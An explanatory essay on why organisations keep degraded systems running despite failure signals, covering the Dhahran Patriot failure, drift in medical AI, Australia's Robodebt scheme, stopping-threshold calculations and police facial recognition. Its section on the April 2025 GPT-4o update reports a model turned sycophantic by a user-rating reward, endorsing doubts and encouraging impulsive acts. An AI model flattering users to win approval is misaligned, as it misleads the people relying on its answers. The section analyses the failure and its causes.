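# Organisational pressure to keep degraded automated systems running despite failure signals

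## Degraded systems, failure signals and the people who decide

Organisations often keep a machine, a piece of software or a unit of people in service after being told that it is faulty or worn out. This decision can be sound, but it sometimes ends in deaths. Armies, space agencies and government offices face it, as do, more recently, hospitals and companies that rely on artificial intelligence (AI).

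A degraded system is one that performs below the standard on which the organisation approved its use, either because it has worsened or because a fault has come to light. The operator is the organisation that runs the system and can switch it off. A failure signal is any evidence of the degradation that reaches the operator, such as an alarm, a test result, a complaint or an accident. Frontline staff work with the system day to day. The person in charge is the commander or manager who decides whether it keeps running. If the system stops, its work passes to the fallback, which may be staff, an older system or nothing. Command pressure means the orders, targets or sanctions that push people to keep the system running after somebody has reported the failure signals.

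A hospital case shows most of these parts. The University of Michigan used a program from the software company Epic to alert staff to patients who might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) recounts that in April 2020 the university paused the program after nurses reported that it was alerting too much. The nurses were the frontline staff, their reports were the failure signal, and the fallback was presumably their own watchfulness and the doctors'. Only command pressure is missing, since the account mentions nobody who insisted that the alerts stay on.

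It can be hard to find the person in charge of a degraded system. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts, nearly all of whom knew that medical AI gets worse with time. Yet the monitoring they described was mostly improvised, and upkeep was often nobody's job. One interviewee recalled a hospital laboratory system that gave wrong results for six months until a researcher noticed by chance that the data made no sense. The interviewees were recruited partly through personal contacts, so the study can't establish how common such episodes are, but it does show that it may be unclear who should receive a failure signal.

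### The difference from automation bias

From outside, automation bias looks much like organisational pressure to ignore failure signals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experimenters invented the product and chose its error rate, so these results measure how people respond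 to supposed AI advice, not how often real tools mislead them.

Those radiologists went along with an error they had not noticed, whereas under command pressure someone has noticed the error and said so. Better error detection by front-line staff would therefore add little. It is more useful to ask whether a report of the fault reached someone who could have stopped the system, and what that person then did.

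Organisational pressure and automation bias sometimes overlap. A manager who believes the dashboard over the technician is also discounting contradictory information, which could fairly be called an indirect form of automation bias. But people can also trust automation too little. *What is Human in Judgment? (2026)*, an experiment with cadets of the US military academy at West Point and members of the public, found that both groups more often rejected correct advice from an algorithm than accepted incorrect advice. If people distrust working systems that readily, some of the complaints managers receive will be mistaken, and a manager who wants more evidence isn't necessarily ignoring anyone.

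### Dhahran, 25 February 1991

During the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery there was meant to intercept it but never fired. Congress's auditor, the US General Accounting Office (GAO), reconstructed the failure in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

A Patriot battery is an air-defence unit with one ground radar, eight missile launchers, a control station and communications equipment. The Army had designed it for use in Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and expected it to run for only a few hours before moving on. Once the radar has picked up something that looks like a Scud, the computer uses the missile's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will appear next. The radar then processes only that patch of sky, called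 the range gate. The battery can engage the missile if it is there, but if the range gate is in the wrong place, the system filters the missile out. In 2003 Patriots failed in the opposite way, by shooting down friendly aircraft.

The Patriot battery's clock correctly counted time in tenths of a second. To convert the count to seconds, the computer multiplied it by 0.1, which has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. In binary, 0.1 is 0.000110011001100…, repeating without end. The computer's 24-bit registers, its working storage, cut this off after 23 places. Robert Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992) calculates the resulting error as 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.0000000954 seconds per tick. Over 100 hours, the clock ticks 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3.6 million times, so the error grows to 0.343 seconds.

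The range gate shifts by that error multiplied by the missile's speed. GAO's figures imply a speed of about 2,000 metres per second, so an error of 0.3433 seconds shifts the gate by the 687 metres in the last row below.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
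| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

(Elsewhere GAO puts a Scud's speed at 3,750 miles per hour, which is nearer 1,700 metres per second and would make the shift about 575 metres. The radar was looking more than half a kilometre off in either case.)

Tracking depends on the interval between two radar pulses, so, as Skeel noticed, the errors would have nearly cancelled if the computer had shortened both times in the same proportion. But while adapting the Patriot to fast ballistic missiles, programmers had added a more accurate way of converting clock time to only some of the roughly half a dozen places in the program that needed it. The computer was therefore subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the result included the whole accumulated error.

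On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army's Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, which maintained the software, received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours of continuous running. The office's officials said that a Patriot cannot track a Scud once the shift reaches 50%. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so a Patriot would reach that limit after 8 × 50/20 = 20 hours. Nobody at the office calculated this, and the officials assumed that the Israelis were unusual and that other users did not run their batteries for eight hours at a stretch. The data came from Israel because US commanders had decided not to attach recorders to their own Patriots, fearing that a recorder might cause an unplanned shutdown.

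The office released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it told users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was on its way, but it didn't give a number of hours. Switching the battery off and on again would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the barracks burned. By then Alpha Battery had run for more than 100 hours, five times the limit.

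The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), published the previous summer, gives a partly different account. Drawing on internal Army papers obtained by the Associated Press, it reported that no alert went to crews in the field, because technicians thought the problem was minor. It also reported that the software tape arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February and sat there uninstalled. The two sets of dates may both be right, if the tape took two days to get from its point of entry to Dhahran. GAO is more specific about the warning, since it dates the message and describes its contents. In neither account did anyone tell the crew to restart the computer every few hours.

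Neither account of Dhahran describes a soldier reporting that Alpha Battery had drifted, or a commander ordering it to stay on regardless. The failure signal reached the organisation but went no further than Huntsville, and the people who could have restarted the battery did not know that they needed to. Dhahran is therefore a borderline case of organisational pressure, because a system with a known fault was left running but neither account shows pressure from command. The cause is also uncertain. Army investigators called the software error only the most likely explanation, and Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds even when they were tracking them.

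### How AI systems degrade

The Patriot's fault at least came with a cut-off, if anyone had calculated it. AI systems rarely offer one.

Most of these systems learn statistical patterns from past data and apply them to new cases, so they can get worse even if nobody changes them. Engineers use the term "data drift" when the inputs move away from the data on which the system learned, as the review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) explains. Concept drift is a change in how the inputs relate to the right answer. The inputs to the Michigan sepsis program changed suddenly when COVID-19 arrived. Wong and colleagues found that its daily alerts across 24 hospitals rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, between three weeks before and three weeks after the first COVID-19 case, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Many of the extra alerts may have been right, because the hospitals had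 cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so their findings show a heavier burden on nurses but do not prove a fault in the program.

Slower decline is harder to see. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody altered the models. One predicted which inpatients would soon need intensive care. Its ability to rank patients by risk, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.82 to 0.81 in the first six months and to 0.78 afterwards. Over the same periods, its calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks match reality and below 1 when they are too extreme, fell from 1.01 to 0.88 and then to 0.71. A hospital that checked only the ranking would have seen almost no change in the first six months, although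 the predicted risks that staff use to decide which patients get attention were already too extreme. The decline was more closely associated with missing and late inputs, such as vital signs that staff had not yet entered, than with changes in the patient population. This is a correlation from four systems in a single organisation, though it held when Kopanitsa left out each system in turn.

Performance decline is common but not inevitable. The review *High Time for Pathology AI* reports that Vela and colleagues found it in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but warns against treating that figure as a forecast for any particular tool.

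Deliberate changes can also degrade a system. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, the AI company Anthropic attributed the decline of its programming assistant to three changes to the product around the model. Staff had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the assistant faster. A bug in a second change kept deleting the assistant's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write more briefly made its code worse. Users had complained since early March, but Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to tell from normal variation, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems.

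Complaints of this sort are ambiguous because a working AI system also makes mistakes. One bad answer proves little, since the fault shows only as a higher rate of errors. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes an earlier bug that sent some requests to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people using the programming assistant in that period had at least one message misrouted, so most users could truthfully report seeing nothing wrong.

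Somebody has to choose how high the rate can climb before the system counts as broken, because the measurements alone don't determine that threshold. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) points out that a shift in a system's predictions is visible at once but does not by itself establish that they have become less accurate. The true outcomes may come late, after three to fourteen days for the sepsis system that Kopanitsa studied and two to eight weeks for a diagnostic one. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, which surveys earlier reviews, concludes that practical standards for such thresholds, and for who is responsible for them, remain incomplete. Without a threshold, a person in charge who says that the system is still good enough may be under pressure, or may be interpreting the same figures differently.

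### Why continuing is sometimes right

A system can fall below its approved standard and still work better than the fallback. The intensive-care model in Kopanitsa's study still ranked patients far better than chance after its performance declined, and a ward that switched it off would need something better to replace it. In air traffic control, the term "degraded modes" describes staff keeping the service running by working around failed equipment. The aviation-safety article *Degraded Modes of Operation* treats this as acceptable provided someone has assessed the risk.

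Some military equipment is designed to let crews override automatic shutdowns. A US Army manual, *TM 9-6115-669-13&P*, describes a setting called Battle Short on a generator that powers a radar. It keeps the generator running through low oil pressure, overheating and several other faults that would normally shut it down, because losing the radar at that moment is worse than ruining the generator. An overload still stops the generator, and the instructions allow crews to use the manual switch only for short periods.

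Weighing harm against the disruption of stopping a system starts with knowing what a stop involves. At Dhahran, a restart took a minute and a half, while installing new software meant at least one to two hours without the battery as Scuds were falling, which a commander might reasonably have put off.

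## How a fault report loses force on its way to the decision

The Israeli data about the Patriot got stuck at a software office in Alabama, and most organisations have several places where a failure signal can get stuck. Whoever sees the fault has to report it. Somebody then condenses the report, along with much else, into a summary for a superior. People also decide whether the fault is a user's mistake, an isolated case or a known problem. Finally, the person in charge has to think it serious enough to act on.

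A report can lose force along this path without anyone lying. If, to use invented numbers, four reports in five survive each of these four stages, only 0.8⁴, or about 41%, reach the decision with their force intact. It helps if several people report the same fault independently. With ten reports, the chance that all of them fail is 0.59¹⁰, or about half of one per cent. But if all ten go through one manager who has already decided that such complaints are baseless, they are no more likely to get through than a single report. Keil, Smith and colleagues (2004), in *Why didn't somebody tell me?*, note that senior managers of large troubled projects often need weeks, months or even years to become fully aware of what has happened.

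### Silence and deafness in software projects

Information systems researchers have studied both the people who report problems and the managers who decide what to do about them, because managers so often keep funding failing software projects. They call the reluctance to pass on bad news the mum effect. *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (Smith, Keil and Depledge, 2001) tested an explanation of it in an experiment that varied, among other things, how much damage would follow if a person kept quiet. The study considered reports to people inside the organisation separately from reports to outsiders, since someone who won't tell a boss may still tell an auditor. *Reporting bad news on software projects* (Keil, Im and Mähring, 2007) adds that people are more reluctant when reporting puts them personally at risk, and that those who do report often lose face.

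Even when someone reports a fault, nothing may change. Cuellar points out in *Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* that failing software projects usually show ample warning signs, and that in many cases a team member has tried to draw attention to them. The deaf effect is the reluctance to hear such news. In *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (2006), Cuellar, Keil and Johnson set out the conditions in which they expected the effect, and suggested that it may explain many of the projects that run on too long.

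Cuellar (2009), in *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting*, found that when decision makers don't find a reporter credible, they tend to regard the bad news as irrelevant and the risk of failure as low, and then ignore or overrule the report. They are also more likely to do this if they have an illusion of control or see their environment as highly political. Lee, Cuellar and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation*, likewise found that the response depends on how relevant decision makers think the message is and how risky they think the project is. Men perceived less risk than women and were more willing to take risks, so they were more likely to ignore or overrule bad news.

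If that is right, a manager may disregard a warning because of who sent it, having concluded that it has little bearing on the decision, and not because they want to avoid it. Improving the wording would then help less than having a more trusted colleague send the same warning.

Studies like these typically ask participants to imagine themselves in a written story about a project and say what they would do. This is a good way to identify causes, because the experimenter can change one detail, such as the damage that silence would do, and keep the rest the same. It can't show how often real managers ignore warnings, because participants have no job to lose and respond to a single message, while a real manager hears versions of the same complaint for months. The project in the story is also generally in real trouble, so disregarding the warning is a mistake. Without false alarms for comparison,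 these experiments can't show whether sceptical participants are too sceptical.

Organisations often dismiss a report as irrelevant by how they categorise it. Ian Watt, a former official who reviewed the accountancy firm KPMG Australia for the government in 2026, found that it had treated a whistleblower's allegations about misuse of client information mainly as an "employment matter". He concluded that the firm had paid too little attention to whether the allegations might be accurate, The Straits Times reported in *Review finds KPMG Australia mishandled whistleblower claims, pause on government work extended*. That case concerned misconduct, but organisations can dismiss fault reports in the same way, as when the British Post Office blamed shortfalls on the users of its Horizon accounting software.

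### How Robodebt worked

The Australian government ran the scheme popularly known as Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services operated it, while the Department of Social Services had the expertise in welfare law and policy. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, traced the warnings that both departments had received.

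Human Services had long compared the income that people on benefits declared with what their employers told the tax office. According to the commission's overview, which the Tasmanian Times reprinted in *Report* (2023), a mismatch used to be only the start of an inquiry. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked their employers for details. Under Robodebt, a computer system prompted recipients to explain the mismatch online. If they didn't reply, or just confirmed the employer's figure, the system spread that income evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year, and used the result to calculate a debt. The government planned 866,857 of these reviews, covering three past financial years. It expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this scheme.

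A hypothetical student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, and claims benefit only while out of work. To keep the sums simple, this example uses invented rates: the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. The student earns nothing in the 13 fortnights on benefit, so is entitled to the full $500 each time and owes nothing. But the system averages the year's income of 13 × $2,000 = $26,000 over 26 fortnights, which gives $1,000 a fortnight and an entitlement of only $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50. It therefore calculates an overpayment of $450 in each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in all. The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring the bill to $6,435.

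Averaging income gives the right answer for somebody with a steady wage, and staff had occasionally used it before, usually with the recipient's agreement. But the law tied the benefit to actual income in each fortnight, and many people on benefits have irregular work.

### What became of the warnings

In late 2014, lawyers inside Social Services advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A former director there told the commission that the advice was as definitive as any he had seen, the broadcaster SBS reported, but a department lawyer said Social Services had not shared it with Human Services. Human Services had its own warning from a 2014 analysis, recounted in the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Just over 95% of the averaged debts in that analysis differed from the amounts calculated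 by hand, though the figure doesn't show how large the differences were.

The substance of the legal objection reached Human Services in January 2015, but officials weakened it as they redrafted it. According to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, an official at Social Services wrote that neither current policy nor legislation supported the proposal, and someone later toned down the wording. Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, sent the objections to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". He then removed mentions of averaging and the need for new legislation from the draft briefing for ministers.

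Social Services got part of its warning back into the briefing that Scott Morrison, the minister for social services, signed on 20 February. The briefing mentioned that the law would have to change, but it was hard to tell from the text that averaging was the reason. The Cabinet's spending committee approved the proposal that went to it on 25 March, which left out averaging and said there would be no change to how the department assessed income.

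In a trial that followed in May and June, about 60% of the 2,600 people did not respond, far more than assumed in the budget. This mattered because the system averaged the income of people who didn't respond. Officials drafted a note on the results for Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, but Withnell decided it should not go to her. The commission thought Campbell might have heard the results orally and preferred not to have them in writing, or that staff might have been afraid to deliver bad news. The second explanation would make this an example of the mum effect outside the laboratory.

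In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, who checked cases for Human Services, told a supervisor and an internal help desk that the process could not gather the information needed to calculate debts properly. Taylor then went to more senior managers, and in January 2017 wrote to Campbell directly. The same day, Campbell assured all staff by email that the media were misrepresenting the scheme and that the department had not changed how it assessed income. The commission found that Campbell failed to engage with the concerns that Taylor and another whistleblower had raised. The Canberra Times reported that Taylor retired that July.

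Human Services began sending 20,000 notices a week in September 2016. By December the public was complaining too, and the press was full of stories about people with demonstrably wrong debts. The minister for human services, Alan Tudge, treated this largely as a usability problem. He made the system easier to use and had staff carry out a manual step before any averaging, but left averaging in place because he believed the Cabinet's decision was binding. Some people with alleged debts died by suicide. Officials reviewed individual cases, but neither department examined the scheme as a whole in response. The commission concluded that the focus on savings meant stopping "was never an option".

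In January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry into the scheme. One of Social Services' own lawyers wrote a new opinion that accepted averaging as a last resort but cited no statute or case. The department sent the Ombudsman this opinion but not the 2014 advice. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over and said that Human Services had since changed the process, which was untrue. The Ombudsman's report in April concluded that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers then used the report, from an inquiry that might have stopped the scheme, to defend it against critics.

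People who disputed their debts could also go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where several members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Human Services followed the tribunal's directions in each case but went on averaging other people's incomes. Nobody published these first-level rulings, so few outsiders could see that tribunal members kept reaching the same conclusion.

The tribunal's reasoning applied to everyone whose income Human Services had averaged without other evidence, but the department ignored this and corrected debts case by case. These corrections can look like responsiveness because a single wrong debt might come from a missing payslip or a confused recipient, and correcting it is the right thing to do.

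In mid-2018 Human Services did refer one such ruling to Social Services, which asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. In August the firm rejected averaging in its draft advice. Social Services did not obtain a final version or act on the draft, and its secretary said she learned of it only in November 2019, according to Lawyers Weekly.

Two Federal Court cases finally stopped the scheme. In March 2019 government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish the debt in the first case. Human Services recalculated that debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling on the method, but it also began seeking an opinion from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers. In September the Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. The government settled the second case, and on 19 November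 2019 it announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

### What later investigators found

The Royal Commission blamed a good deal of this on dishonesty. Later investigators agreed only in part.

In *Part A*, a taskforce at the Australian Public Service Commission describes how it examined 16 current and former officials under the civil service's code of conduct. The New Daily (2024) reported that the taskforce found 12 breaches by Campbell, including failures to seek legal advice and to respond adequately to whistleblowers.

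The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first decided not to investigate. It reconsidered after an inspector faulted its head's handling of a conflict of interest. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six. It found that Withnell intentionally misled officials at Social Services in 2015, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The finding against Wilson was based partly on the omission of the 2014 advice from the department's first reply. The NACC did not refer either for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, who included Campbell and Morrison. This is compatible with the breaches that the taskforce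 found, because the NACC distinguished corruption from serious maladministration.

The NACC's evidence also indicates that the legal warning lost force partly because people who had given it stopped believing it, which makes its disappearance look less like a simple cover-up. Two of the Social Services officials who had objected to the proposal decided in March 2015 that no new law was necessary. The Human Services staff who designed the scheme honestly believed that it introduced nothing new in principle, because compliance officers had long averaged income when they could find no better evidence. The difference was that the officers had looked for better evidence first.

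The NACC also listed, among the main causes of Withnell's conduct, unreasonable pressure from Withnell's superior, Malisa Golightly, who pushed staff to deliver the scheme on an unrealistic timetable despite concerns they had clearly identified. Morrison's role is less clear. The Royal Commission concluded that officials had failed to give frank advice partly because of direction from the minister. The NACC accepted Morrison's evidence, supported by the officials it questioned, that he had never asked to proceed without legislation.

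### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Warnings about Robodebt conflicted with savings targets and political commitments. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had to weigh a much vaguer warning against favourable test results.

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that its answers were aimed at pleasing users, even by endorsing their doubts, feeding their anger or encouraging impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a provisional explanation. OpenAI trains its models by rewarding some answers more than others, and the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users can favour agreeable answers, so this probably weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

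Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test appeared to like it. Expert staff who spend time talking to each new model had told the company that the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not specifically reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but its release process included no test for it. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update on the expert staff's impressions alone, and chose to release it.

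By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 2 May the programmer Simon Willison wrote that he thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers (Willison, 2025).

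The A/B test was weak evidence because sycophancy is a fault that makes people like the answers. Good ratings would be expected from a sycophantic model as well as from a better one. The result could reasonably reassure OpenAI that the model wasn't rude or useless, but it should have done little to settle the testers' unease.

Human Services defended Robodebt with a similarly flawed figure. It announced that about 80% of its first letters in late 2016 had led to a debt, and critics replied that this meant a 20% error rate. Both sides assumed the debts were real. The system produced debts by averaging whenever people failed to respond, so a high percentage was not evidence of accuracy. By late January 2017, 76% of people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging. The comparison with hand-calculated debts did test accuracy, and Human Services had held it since 2014.

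In both organisations, a number that could not have revealed the fault counted for more than the people who suspected it. Before using a favourable number to dismiss a complaint, a manager can ask whether the number would have been different if the complaint were true. These cases don't justify preferring impressions to measurements in general.

Unlike Robodebt, OpenAI's update did not keep running for long once the fault was clear. The company has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good.

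### False alarms and the need to filter

Managers can reasonably reply that they could not do their jobs if they treated every report as a crisis. Robodebt was one of 51 proposals from Morrison's portfolio in a single budget, and the committee met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks. Ministers worked from the finance department's summaries and seldom looked at the attached documents. The NACC accepted that ministers had to rely on officials to get through the work, and that Morrison had no particular reason to suspect the one misleading proposal.

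Hindsight can also make the people who complained seem more reliable than they were. OpenAI published its testers' doubts because they turned out to be right, but it doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that were fine. If they often did, holding back every update that felt slightly off would have stopped many good ones. Anthropic similarly could not at first distinguish early complaints about its programming assistant from normal variation.

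This defence suits OpenAI better than it suits the departments behind Robodebt. OpenAI's testers had a vague impression, though a test for sycophancy might have produced firmer evidence before release. The legal objection to Robodebt was specific and came from people whose job was to know the law. The departments could have checked it by asking an independent lawyer, and the NACC thought competent independent advice would very likely have prevented the scheme from being approved without new legislation. A flood of false alarms does not explain why Human Services went so long without outside advice on the method.

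Managers who have to filter reports can still count the ones they filter out. A hundred complaints that each look like a user's mistake may together show a fault, but only if somebody adds them up. Several of the Royal Commission's recommendations try to make that happen. One would have Human Services' successor, Services Australia, identify tribunal rulings that raise wider legal questions and alert senior officials to them. Others would require the departments to finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had decided not to. Officials told the NACC that the government had put most of the recommendations about its lawyers into effect by February 2026.

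## Why continuing looks cheaper to the person in charge

Even when a fault report reaches the person in charge intact, they have to weigh it against the losses from stopping. Those losses are usually certain and immediate, while the harm from continuing may never happen. A short calculation shows when stopping is worth it, and how a manager can do it honestly and still get a different answer from everyone else.

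### The stopping threshold

Suppose a degraded system has a probability p of causing serious harm on any given day, the harm would cost L, and stopping the system costs C a day in lost service. Running it for one more day then costs pL on average, so stopping is cheaper if pL is greater than C, which means p is greater than C/L. This ratio is called the stopping threshold.

Suppose a stop costs $200,000 a day and an accident would cost $50 million. Stopping costs less than running if the daily probability of an accident is above 200,000/50,000,000, or 0.4%. If engineers estimate that probability at 1%, another day of running costs $500,000 on average, so the system should stop.

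But the manager who decides doesn't bear all of these costs. If the manager bears a share t of the cost of stopping and a share s of the loss from an accident, the manager gains from stopping only if p × sL is greater than tC, so the manager's threshold is tC/(sL). Suppose the lost service comes entirely out of the manager's budget (t = 1), while nine-tenths of the harm from an accident would fall on customers and strangers (s = 0.1). The manager's threshold is then 200,000/5,000,000, or 4%. At a risk of 1%, stopping would cost the manager $200,000 a day to avoid an expected loss of $50,000. The manager therefore continues, and everyone together is $300,000 a day worse off on average.

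The manager's share of a loss need not be money. A superior who punishes missed targets raises t, the manager's share of the loss from a stoppage, by making each day of stoppage worse for the manager but not for anyone else. Expecting to leave the job soon can lower s, the manager's share of the loss from an accident. If the chance of an accident is 1% a day, the chance of getting through 30 days without one is 0.99³⁰, or 74%, so a manager who expects to change jobs within the month has little reason to fear one.

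The distortion can also work in the opposite direction. An official who would lose their job over an accident but almost nothing when the public goes without a service might have t = 0.1 and s = 1. That official's threshold is 0.04%, a tenth of what it should be, so they will shut down systems that ought to keep running. Making managers suffer more for accidents is therefore not enough, because their incentives match everyone else's only when t and s are equal.

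So far the calculation has assumed that stopping the system removes the risk, but the fallback often carries risk too. If it causes the same harm with daily probability q, stopping saves only (p − q)L. If the engineers' estimate of p is still 1% and q is 0.7%, the degraded system adds 0.3 percentage points of daily risk, and the expected excess harm is $150,000 a day. Stopping costs $200,000 a day, so continuing is right. A critic who compares the faulty system with a perfect one ignores q, and a manager can underestimate it by assuming that staff who last did the work by hand years ago are still as safe as they were then.

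C depends on the kind of stop available. At Dhahran, even a very small p would have justified a quick restart, though not necessarily the longer stop to install new software. Someone who asks only whether to stop or continue may never consider a shorter stop.

### What an alarm should change

The person in charge rarely knows p. What arrives is an alarm or a complaint, which may be false. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, gives the belief in a fault that is justified after an alarm:

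P(fault given alarm) = P(alarm given fault) × P(fault) / P(alarm)

P(alarm) is the total probability of an alarm, whether true or false. Suppose the chance of a fault was 2% before the alarm, and the alarm sounds 90% of the time if there is a fault and 10% of the time if there isn't. True alarms have a probability of 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 and false ones 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098. The probability of a fault after the alarm is therefore 0.018/(0.018 + 0.098), or 15.5%. This is nearly eight times higher than before, but the alarm is still probably false.

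If a second, independent alarm of the same quality sounds, the starting probability is now 15.5%, and it rises to 0.9 × 0.155 / (0.9 × 0.155 + 0.1 × 0.845) ≈ 62%. If the second check is clean instead, the probability falls back to 2%.

To use these beliefs in the stopping calculation, assume that a real fault brings a 1% daily risk of the $50 million accident, that a sound system brings none, and that the fallback is safe. After one alarm, p is 15.5% of 1%, or 0.155%. This is below the 0.4% threshold, so the manager can reasonably keep going while somebody runs the second check. After two alarms, p is 0.62%, and the system should stop. But the manager whose own threshold is 4% would keep going even if the fault were certain, because p would still be only 1%. Only a change in who bears the costs could alter this manager's decision.

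All this depends on the alarms being independent. Two warning lights wired to one broken sensor count as a single alarm, and so do fifty complaints from people who read the same newspaper story. The opposite error is to treat every alarm as the first. Someone who dismisses each alarm as probably false and returns to an estimate of 2% will never get past 15.5%, however many alarms sound. Human Services did something like this when it treated each tribunal ruling against Robodebt as a separate case.

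### The Police National Database

British police faced a choice of this kind in 2024. The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs that forces took of people they detained. An officer with a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a security camera image, can search the database for the same face. The Home Office, the interior ministry that provides the database, reports in its *Summary* (2025) that forces run around 25,000 searches a month. The software scores each photograph for its similarity to the suspect's picture and returns those that score above a match threshold, a software setting unrelated to the stopping threshold. Lowering the match threshold finds more of the right people but also more of the wrong ones.

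After an update in 2021, the software returned seven times as many correct matches in Home Office tests the next year, but it also made more false matches for women than for men (Wilding and Boffey, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, December 2025). The ministry then commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to examine the bias.

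For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), researchers used pictures of 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs. In 3,513 searches the database contained another picture of the same person, so the software should have found it. In 3,914 it did not, so any match was false. The results, in per cent of searches, depended heavily on the match threshold:

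| | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right person returned | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 97.4 | 91.9 |
| False match, all groups | 32.6 | 13.1 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| False match, white men | 8.4 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| False match, white women | 14.9 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| False match, Asian men | 38.6 | 15.8 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| False match, Asian women | 48.0 | 20.9 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
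| False match, Black men | 26.8 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| False match, Black women | 71.6 | 38.5 | 9.9 | 1.2 | 0.0 |

The false match rate also varied by age. At 0.80, it was 5.2% in searches for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over about 40.

Press reports often repeated that Black women were almost 100 times as likely as white women to get a false match. That ratio comes from the 0.80 column and is unreliable, because the 0.1% rate for white women represents a single false match in what must have been about 800 searches. At 0.70 the ratio is about five. Even so, the gap between white people and the other two groups at 0.80 was far too large to be chance.

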